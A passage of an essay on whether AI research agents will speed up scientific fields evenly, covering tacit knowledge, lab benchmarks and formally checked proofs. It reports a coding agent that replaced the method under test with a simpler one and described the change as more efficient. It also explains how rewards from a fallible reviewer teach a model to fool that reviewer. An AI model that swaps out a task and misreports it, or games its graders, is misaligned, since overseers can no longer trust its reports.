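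Tools can also move in other directions. Claude wrote a routine for controlling errors during a statistical analysis of language data, and Schwartz then reused it in population genetics. This supports the generalist view because every new program stays in the toolkit, so a field that comes late can start with the tools written for earlier fields, even if the underlying model has not improved.

### Correct results that nobody needed

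Schwartz could usually tell when Claude's claims about physics were wrong, and they often were. In other fields he had no way to judge. He began asking specialists, and according to Sina they each gave him nearly the same answer, that the technical work was sound but the result wasn't very interesting.

In ecology, Claude worked on the neutral theory of biodiversity, which is used to study how far luck alone could explain the rise and fall of species in a forest. A 2005 formula made an exact test possible in principle, but for twenty years nobody had managed to evaluate it on a large real dataset. Claude evaluated it for the tropical forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and found that the mix of tree species was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the calculation but said most ecologists would care little about the result,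 since they already knew that real forests aren't neutral. He suggested subtracting what luck could explain and studying the remainder, which reflects competition and natural selection. That led to a simple model of how trees live and die that fits the Panama data well, and the collaborators are now trying to extend it to other forests.

Something similar happened in population genetics, where Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 problem about how natural selection affects rare mutations and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Michael Desai, a biologist at Harvard, thought the mathematics was good but the question was of limited value, and proposed looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. Claude analysed 5.7 billion such pairs in the genomes of 113 Gambians. Gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short stretch of DNA from one chromosome over the matching stretch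 on its partner, could explain about 95% of the departures from the standard model of ancestry. Most classical methods for analysing linked mutations ignore this process, so the result could affect a lot of other work.

An economics project needed less redirection. Leading journals ask authors to supply their data and code, but checking these by hand is slow. With the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro, Schwartz built a system that translated about 30,000 programs into open-source languages and reran the code for 4,452 papers from five top journals. At least one number failed to match in 3,460 of the papers. Many of the mismatches may be trivial, but economists had already decided that such checks were worth doing, so general skill at coding and statistics was enough for much of the work.

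These projects show that one model can do useful technical work in a surprising range of fields. They are much weaker evidence that it would speed those fields up evenly. Schwartz and his collaborators chose 36 problems out of about 400, looking for ones that suited the model. A field whose main difficulty is getting data, or deciding what its concepts mean, would offer fewer such problems. Most of the results outside physics are in manuscripts so recent that other specialists have had little time to respond. Anthropic also funded the toolkit and published Schwartz's account of it, although the views are his own.

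### Could an agent learn to choose the question?

The main objection to the generalist view is that a person who knew the field had already done the hardest part. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this objection to BACON in 1992, pointing out that the program received exactly the data it needed. Someone had already decided to compare the planets' distances with their periods, and to measure the distances from the Sun, which makes sense only after Copernicus. Kepler had to pick out those two quantities from everything else that astronomers had recorded or guessed about the planets. Once they are chosen, finding the relation between them takes a few lines of arithmetic. O'Dwyer and Desai gave Claude roughly the same help that BACON got from its programmers.

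Supporters of general AI for science also leave this part to people, at least for now. Schwartz describes a human setting the targets and standards while Claude does the computations. Kohli says his group first looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would make many other discoveries possible, and then builds a system to suit the problem.

The generalist can reply that choosing questions is also a skill, and that an agent might learn it. Simon regarded finding a problem as a kind of problem solving. The experts' suggestions could be rules of thumb at a higher level than BACON's. O'Dwyer advised subtracting the part you understand and studying what is left, which is also how particle physicists look for new particles. Desai advised looking at how mutations vary together instead of one at a time, as statisticians do with variables in every field. O'Dwyer found the first result dull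 because ecologists already knew forests aren't neutral, and a model could learn that from the ecology literature.

However, knowing the rule is easier than knowing when to use it. Claude's training data presumably included many discussions of subtracting backgrounds, but it still presented the first ecology result as a major finding. Tang and Yang's evidence that agents' ideas cluster near their starting literature also supports this point. Developers could use citations, reviews and the later history of each field to train models to predict which results specialists will value. A model trained this way might learn what is fashionable, but human researchers run that risk too.

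How evenly this would help depends on how much of each field's judgement about which problems matter is in writing. A model can learn from published arguments and from the record of which problems proved fruitful. It has much less to learn from if specialists mostly pass on this judgement in conversation, as O'Dwyer did when he told Schwartz that his colleagues would shrug.

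## The case that each field depends on unwritten knowledge

Specialists teach each other by word of mouth which problems matter, which instruments drift in hot weather, and what a failing experiment looks like in its first hour. If every field depends on knowledge like this, an agent trained on published text would progress quickly in each field and then stall, sooner in fields where specialists have written down less.

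The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this view its slogan in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers, but you couldn't describe it well enough for someone else to do the same. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. When the bicycle starts to tip to one side, the rider steers towards that side, and moving in a curve pushes her back upright. The curve she needs follows a simple rule:

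radius of the curve = speed² ÷ (g × tan(angle of lean))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so a slow rider has to turn much more sharply. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it doesn't keep a beginner from falling off.

Polanyi thought that scientists learn much of their craft through example and practice. He described a medical student who looks at chest X-rays while specialists discuss them. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, and suspects the experts of making things up. After a few weeks, the student begins to see the lungs and follow the discussion. Polanyi saw the same problem in industry when a light bulb-blowing machine, newly imported to Hungary, failed for a year to make one flawless bulb while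 an identical machine ran well in Germany.

A machine may still be able to learn what people can't put into words. Nobody wrote down the rules for recognising faces, but programs now do it very well because they learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs. Polanyi's medical student was also learning from pictures with expert commentary, which is close to how developers train models that handle images. His claim therefore counts much more against learning science from instructions than against learning it from examples. But an agent would need the examples, and in many fields nobody has collected them.

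### Who managed to copy the laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which the instructions were public. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which sends an electrical discharge across carbon dioxide gas at ordinary air pressure. The laser was cheap and looked simple, and several British laboratories set out to build their own. Collins interviewed the people involved and published his findings in 1974.

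No laboratory got a laser to work from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a move of staff. Advice from a go-between who knew the literature but had never built one was not enough. Some laboratories had the right contacts and still failed.

Rivalry was part of the reason. One scientist told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, though not the whole truth. But even builders who wanted to tell the whole truth couldn't have, because in the early days nobody knew that the wire from the capacitor to the electrode had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire without thinking about it. Others arranged the parts in what seemed a more convenient way, used a longer wire, and had no idea why their laser didn't fire.

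This was a small study, and the laboratories with good contacts may also have had better staff or more money. Still, Collins found something similar a generation later. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after someone sets it vibrating, a property that matters for detecting gravitational waves. For about twenty years, nobody in the West could match their figures. A group in Glasgow did so in 1999, after its members and the Russians had spent time in each other's laboratories. The Glasgow group learned, among other things, how a Russian experimenter greased the fine thread that held the crystal, sometimes by running it over his skin.

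### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins argued that people had been using the word "tacit" for three different things.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but hasn't. They may be keeping it secret, may not realise that other people lack it, or may never have noticed it, as with the length of the wire. An agent could get it from text once someone wrote it down. It could also ask, or run enough experiments to find out.

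*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collins pointed out that people can't ride by following a formula because they react too slowly. If gravity were so weak that a falling bicycle took a minute to hit the ground, a rider could calculate each turn. A computer with good sensors is fast enough to do that on Earth. An agent could therefore acquire this kind of knowledge from sensors and practice, and sometimes it won't need it at all. A pipetting robot, for example, doesn't have to learn to keep a steady hand.

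*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one in traffic also requires knowing what a driver's glance means and who is likely to give way. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. In science, collective knowledge includes knowing how much evidence is enough and whose measurements to trust. Collins thought a machine could acquire such knowledge only by living in a society as people do, and he saw no prospect of that.

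Collins spent decades talking with gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics. In 2006 he and a physicist each answered a set of questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two picked Collins. So someone can learn to talk like an expert without touching the equipment. But Collins learned from conversation, and he doubted that reading, which language models rely on, could replace it. His favourite example was a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, which reported a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. It appeared in a physics journal and looked like any other paper, but specialists had stopped believing Weber years before and ignored it. Nobody bothered to refute it, so a reader from outside had no written warning. A model could use the paper's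 low citation count as a clue, but good papers that everyone overlooked have few citations too.

### What papers leave out

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that journals favour conclusions over process and positive results over negative ones, so a model trained on papers learns from a selective record. Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that could replace the liquid that carries lithium ions in a battery. Experienced researchers know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, which impressive measurements really reflect the shape of the sample, and which families of materials several groups have tried and dropped. Without that knowledge, an agent could rank a material first that three laboratories have already given up on, and a literature search wouldn't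 reveal the problem because nobody published those failures.

Bisht and colleagues also worry that models don't learn when to abandon an idea. They cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models working in simulated laboratories could extend known results a little but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that, according to the textbooks, no crystal could produce, and he later won a Nobel Prize for it. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have rejected the pattern because it contradicted the training data. They may be right, but most crystallographers also rejected it at first, despite having the field's tacit knowledge.

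Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker reports mistakes within seconds, but mathematicians also leave their failures out of papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke found GPT-5 Pro often overconfident about existing methods when it worked on problems posed by Paul Erdős. They weren't surprised, because mathematical papers rarely discuss why the obvious approach fails. Agents have since solved long-standing problems despite this gap, probably because they can try the obvious approach, see it fail and move on. Rebuilding the missing record this way could take an afternoon in mathematics, but it could take years in battery research, where one attempt to make a material can take months.

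### Four attempts at a paper

Trehan and Chopra tested how far AI agents could get in research with little help. They limited the test to machine learning, where all the work happens on a computer. Six linked agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled steps from proposing an idea to outlining the paper, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the programs and ran the experiments. Starting from more than 135 papers, the system and its human supervisors chose four ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth, a way to detect attempts to get round a model's safety training, became a paper. It was accepted by a conference for AI-written research, which took 48 of 254 submissions.

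Some of the agents' choices look like those of a newcomer who has read a lot but never worked in the area. One project needed an environment for the card game Hanabi, and the instructions said to search for the latest version. The coding agent skipped the search and installed an old, well-known one. Another time, the agent loaded a safety dataset as if the columns were the usual "Prompt" and "Response", although the instructions said to handle the dataset's own fields properly.

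The most serious mistakes came when a task ran slowly. In one case, the agent was testing an idea that combined a particular model of an environment with a method that plans ahead by searching a tree of possible actions. Training hit a time limit with 1% of the steps complete. The agent treated the delay as a fault, replaced the tree search with a much simpler standard method, and described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. The program then ran, but it no longer tested the idea. Someone who has trained such models would know that slow training is normal and that the planning method was the point of the experiment.

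These examples support the tacit-knowledge view less than they first seem to. In several of them, the agent failed to use explicit knowledge that it had in writing. Claude Code, for example, kept using an outdated command for sharing files even though its instructions included the current documentation. Better models may not make this mistake, and the systems here date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. Misreading a slow run as a broken one is a better example of missing craft knowledge, although a single sentence in the instructions could have supplied it.

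### Tests on raw laboratory data

Published figures show experiments that worked, while daily laboratory work is full of smudged images and conflicting results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests built from published charts may miss this. In November 2026 the company released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw data. Sina's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) explains that OpenAI prepared it with Ligo, an enzyme design company, using real experiments. Agents receive gel images, photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and must interpret them, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

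With a high allowance for reasoning, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Astra's errors were often basic. In one task it correctly saw that a gel contained two patterns of bands, but matched them to the wrong samples and so picked the wrong colony. When it counted colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted blank spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautioned that a better score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

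A later model scored 23 points higher than an earlier one, so training can probably teach such skills. The increase suggests that models can learn from images much of what a technician learns by looking at gels, as Polanyi's medical student learned to read X-rays. But BioBasicsBench tests only whether a model can read data that somebody else has produced.

Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for agents than identifying what something is. Reilly and colleagues tested five agents using the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions. The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was and 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

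They then gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five key decisions that every agent had got wrong. Each hint pointed towards evidence Astra already had without stating the answer, and Astra got all five right. In one case, a laboratory was choosing the conditions for an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments. One option gave fragment lengths that peaked at 210 letters of DNA, with few long fragments. The other peaked at 238 but left a lot of DNA uncut. All five agents chose the second because of its higher peak. When told to judge the whole distribution of sizes, Astra chose the first, as the laboratory had.

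A senior colleague might give a student that hint. It fits in a sentence, so Collins would call it relational knowledge, and the model could use it at once. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models already have the biological knowledge but don't reliably recall it when it matters. However, whoever wrote the hint knew the answer, and so knew which of many sound pieces of advice to give. An agent on its own has to work out which advice applies. The evidence is also thin, because each hinted task was run only once, and the company that made the test sells data of this kind.

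### From simulation to real equipment

Reading and deciding can both happen on a screen, but another test reported by Sina, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), used real experiments. It connected seven models to two automated laboratories, where they carried out 4,079 experiments. A model proposed a recipe, machines mixed and measured it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. In most of the recipe-finding tasks, the model had only 12 rounds.

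Models did far better in simulation than with real equipment. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on recipe-finding in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. In Sydney, three of 54 runs met the strict standard for matching a colour with four ingredients, and none of 54 met it with eight. Part of the gap between simulated and real results must come from measurement noise, which would also lower a human chemist's score. Sina gives no human scores for comparison.

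The most informative runs were those in which the pipettes began to deliver the wrong volumes partway through and nobody told the model. The models got back to the target in 12 of these 20 runs. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed, but it kept mixing data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, found a similar inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered. Gemini had the best score for finding recipes but recovered in none of its three affected runs.

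Good technicians learn to sense when a machine has gone wrong, partly from how things sound and look. The models had only a stream of measurements, but these were enough for Claude to detect the fault. Its trouble was reasoning about what to do next, and a better model could do that without a body. A task that involved dispensing thick resin comes closer to requiring physical skill. As the resin became more viscous, the models' combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9%. A person would probably slow down on seeing the liquid cling to the tip. It is still unclear whether a model could learn the same adjustment from a camera and a few hundred attempts.

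Another way to isolate the effect of hands-on knowledge is to give AI models to people who lack it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. The AI group did not do significantly better on the main measure, although the results tended to favour it.

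Having expert text on demand made little measurable difference to the novices, but this supports Polanyi less strongly than it seems to, because some of them were following bad instructions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, though models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. The trial doesn't show how the novices would have done with good advice throughout, so it leaves open how much of their difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge.

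### Learning a project's unwritten rules

Software offers a cleaner test, because researchers can measure how an agent performs with and without particular pieces of unwritten knowledge. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common coding agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 19.1% of tasks drawn from specialised software projects. The agent still failed most of the tasks when the researchers gave it the source code of everything the solution depended on. Asking it to explore the project and summarise what it found added very little.

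The failures involved unwritten rules that every developer on a project knew. In one task, the agent had to set up a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Such a system converts each question and passage into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. This project put every question in a standard template before converting it, so the passages needed the same template for their numbers to be comparable. The agent converted the passages without it. It also failed to register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program would look for it, so those parts switched to a default model without warning. The agent's code ran without an error message but failed every test. Nothing in its reasoning suggested that it thought anything was missing.

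PRAXIS is a method for finding such rules through practice. It works in four steps:

1. It takes functions that already exist in the project, deletes their contents and has the agent rewrite them. It runs the new and original versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the outputs differ. The agent then has up to three rounds to fix its version.
2. The agent turns these differences into short rules, each with the situation it applies to, the evidence for it and a level of confidence.
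3. The method attaches each rule to the relevant piece of code, and to other code that depends on it.
4. When the agent later opens or edits that code for a new task, the rule appears automatically. The agent doesn't have to know that it should look for one.

The success rate rose from 19.1% to 32.1%. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the practice in the first step with extracting rules from the source code, the rate was 27.5%, so practice uncovered things that reading the code did not. The benefit varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 rising from 16.0% to 42.8% and Qwen3.6-Plus gaining only about 1.5 percentage points.

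Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on bugs in real scientific software. These are the shares of bugs that the agent fixed:

| Scientific domain | Without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum information | 51.9% | 55.6% | 3.7 |
| Molecular dynamics | 33.3% | 35.2% | 1.9 |
| Quantum chemistry | 31.9% | 36.2% | 4.3 |
| Numerical relativity | 23.7% | 28.8% | 5.1 |
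| Cheminformatics | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.4 |
| All domains | 27.2% | 31.2% | 4.0 |

The agent's performance improved in every domain, which supports the claim that each has useful unwritten rules. But the gains were small compared with the differences between domains. The agent fixed over half the bugs in quantum information and almost none in cheminformatics, with or without the rules. Either PRAXIS found only a small part of what was missing, or most of the difference between domains has other causes, such as harder bugs. If missing conventions were the main reason agents do better in some fields than in others, we would expect supplying them to close more of the gap.

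### Is it only unrecorded?

PRAXIS gives some support to the most common reply to Polanyi and Collins, that a lot of tacit knowledge is just unrecorded. People didn't write it down because writing is tedious and their colleagues were nearby. On this view, laboratories that log every step and film every procedure will produce the examples that models now lack, and agents will discover the rest through practice.

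Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and co-workers used old laboratory notebooks to train a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model's recommended conditions for new compounds succeeded more often than those chosen by experienced chemists. The result shows that missing failures matter and that a laboratory can supply them if it kept its notes. Companies are now trying to record failures deliberately. According to Sina, Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 and is using automated laboratories to gather data that the literature leaves out, including failures.

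Practice has also worked in the laboratory. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient, using the results of each round to plan the next while human scientists did the physical work. The same model tested more than 36,000 mixtures in the robotic laboratory that cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. In a case like this, an agent doesn't need an expert's intuition about which mixtures are promising, because it can test far more of them than a chemist could by hand.

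The reply is weaker where there is no correct result to compare an attempt with. PRAXIS could show the agent its mistakes because it had the original code for comparison. A chemist whose synthesis fails usually has no correct version to run alongside it, and physical experiments also limit how quickly anyone can practise. Video also leaves it unclear what went right or wrong, since a film of the Moscow experiment would have shown the Russian running the thread over his skin along with many details that made no difference. With records of several hundred attempts, a model could compare the successes with the failures and work out which details mattered, but Collins's laser builders had only a handful of lasers between them.

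So far, the evidence mostly concerns relational knowledge. People could have written down the conventions that PRAXIS found, the one-sentence hints and the failed crystals, and agents did better once they had them. The AISLE experiments also test somatic knowledge a little, and in them models struggled with real equipment, but each run was too short to rule out that practice would help. A field that hands its bench work to robots no longer depends on skilled hands, although someone still has to set up the robots.

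Almost none of this evidence tests collective knowledge. O'Dwyer's and Desai's advice to Schwartz comes closest, but a few anecdotes can't establish whether an agent needs to belong to a field to judge what its members will value. How evenly research would speed up depends partly on which kind of knowledge agents lack. If most of it is relational, their stalls should be temporary, and short in fields such as software where recording and practice are easy. A lack of collective knowledge would last longer and affect every field, including mathematics, because communities keep changing their minds about what is worth knowing. An agent could perhaps pick up some collective knowledge by reading a laboratory's messages and sitting in on its meetings for a year, but no agent in these experiments had that chance.

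## The case that progress follows what can be checked

An agent that lacks a field's unwritten knowledge can still do well if it finds out quickly when it is wrong, as the coding agents did when they practised on existing code. On this view, how much a field speeds up depends mainly on how easily its results can be checked. A number theorist with a proof and a programmer with a set of tests should gain about equally, and both should gain more than a designer who wants to know whether people will enjoy the finished program.

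Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes this point using the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but in most fields refutations are still slow and expensive. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist, one of the company's agents, how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was the hypothesis his team had spent most of a decade working to prove, in work that was still unpublished. But the team's laboratory results were the only reason to believe the first explanation over the fourth.

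### Training and selection

A reliable check helps in two ways, starting with training. A developer collects problems, such as equations to solve or programs to write, and the model attempts each one many times. A program marks each attempt by comparing the answer with a known one, running tests or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in successful attempts. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution or read the attempts, so the model can make millions of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way, with no human examples of reasoning, had raised its score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Such training may or may not also improve work that no program can mark.

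A check also helps after training, because the agent can make many attempts and keep only those that pass. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, generates many candidate programs, scores them and uses the best to produce the next generation.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a hard problem and has a probability *p* of getting it right each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* is right is:

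1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, then 5,000 attempts will include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A perfect checker will find it. So an agent that fails 99.9% of the time will almost certainly succeed if someone can pay for the attempts.

Now replace the perfect checker with a reviewer who accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. That would be a good record for a human expert who reads difficult work quickly. The table gives the average results for 5,000 attempts, of which five are right:

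| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| One reviewer | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 4.1 | 12.5 | 24% |
| Three reviewers, all must accept | 3.6 | 0.6 | 85% |

With a single reviewer, more attempts don't help, because right and wrong answers accumulate in the same proportion. Adding reviewers does help, but the last two rows apply only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all accept a wrong answer for the same reason, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing.

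The reviewer's errors matter much less on easier problems. If the agent is right one time in ten, two-thirds of the answers that a single reviewer accepts are right. Checkability should therefore matter most for problems at the limit of agents' abilities, where most attempts fail. If the developer used the single reviewer's verdicts as rewards in training on the hard problem, about 98% of the rewards would go to wrong answers, and the model would learn to produce answers that fool the reviewer.

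### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

Most of the evidence for this view comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science in autumn 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute posed it in 2000. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

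OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. It told some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them that solution, and shared the most useful ideas from each group with the rest. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

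The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on this problem, roughly as much text as a million books. OpenAI executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The controversy concerns Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on closely related equations.

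The agents built on each other's partial results and people steered them, so this was not thousands of independent attempts with one winner. OpenAI describes Lean only as a last step. If Lean played no earlier part, the agents had to judge ordinary mathematical arguments well enough to stay on track for 88 hours. That counts against a narrow version of the view, in which only a formal checker matters. But mathematicians write even informal arguments in steps that a careful reader can test one at a time, so these arguments are still much easier to check than work in most fields.

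### Permanents and matrix products

On 23 November Anthropic, and later that day OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about how many steps certain calculations need. It concerns two quantities that you can compute from a square grid of numbers, called the determinant and the permanent. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 as an example. There are six ways to pick three of its numbers so that each row and each column supplies one, such as 1, 5 and 9. Multiplying the numbers in each set gives six products, and both quantities combine them:

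determinant = 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0  
permanent = 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

The permanent differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs, but the minus signs make shortcuts possible. For a 100 by 100 grid, a computer can find the determinant in about a million steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take around 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. The new theorem rules out any method for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication and whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size *n*, such as n³ or n¹⁰.

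The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of roughly 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's minimum is slightly lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both results cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so no experiment could have established them. But the proofs are finite, so a program can check them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Anthropic released its 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean before any human mathematician had checked it.

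A day later OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. With the method taught in school, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies it by seven. In October OpenAI's agents found one that takes about n^(9/4) steps for n-by-n matrices, which multiplies the work by about 4.8, and in November they proved that no method has a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the exponent was 2, which would have multiplied the work by four. In a field without proofs, the agents would have had to persuade those colleagues some other way, and might well have failed.

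### What a Lean check establishes

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct (Fortnow, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The user states a theorem in Lean's language and writes a proof in steps small enough for the program to confirm each one from definitions and earlier results. Writing such proofs used to be very slow, and the best-known projects needed teams of volunteers.

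Agents have made this step much faster. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year effort to put a proof into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed a Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Agents therefore benefit from proof checkers and also increase how much mathematics people can check by computer.

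Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks correct but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Checking what a statement means can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of one famous theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the crucial ones.

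He also looked at the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Fewer than half (290) came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Three of the papers without Lean code have since turned out to contain a sign error. That is a small number, but few people had read the rest closely.

A certified proof may also teach people very little at first. One of the October results was the Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that have passed Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts'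 *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Other researchers can build on a theorem without understanding its proof, so the result still counts as progress. But mathematicians often value a proof mostly for its methods, and people still have to work those out at human speed.

### Proofs about software

Programmers have used a weaker kind of check for decades. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Testing every possible input is impractical, since there are about 3 × 10³⁸ inputs that are 16 bytes long. A proof can cover them all, but proofs about software used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

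Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) says the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz. Claude didn't have to decide what to prove. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the existing tests became formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test programs fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof checker. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

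These results support the view in a practical field where the benefits are immediate. But "this program never makes a memory error" is an unusually easy property to state, and a library can satisfy it and still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but Buzzard's experience with Lean statements also suggests this.

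Models can also find some errors that automatic checks rarely catch. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs where software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, usually without crashing. It compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Models can therefore do useful work without an automatic check, although someone who knows what the program is for may still have to confirm each bug.

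### Is checkability the cause?

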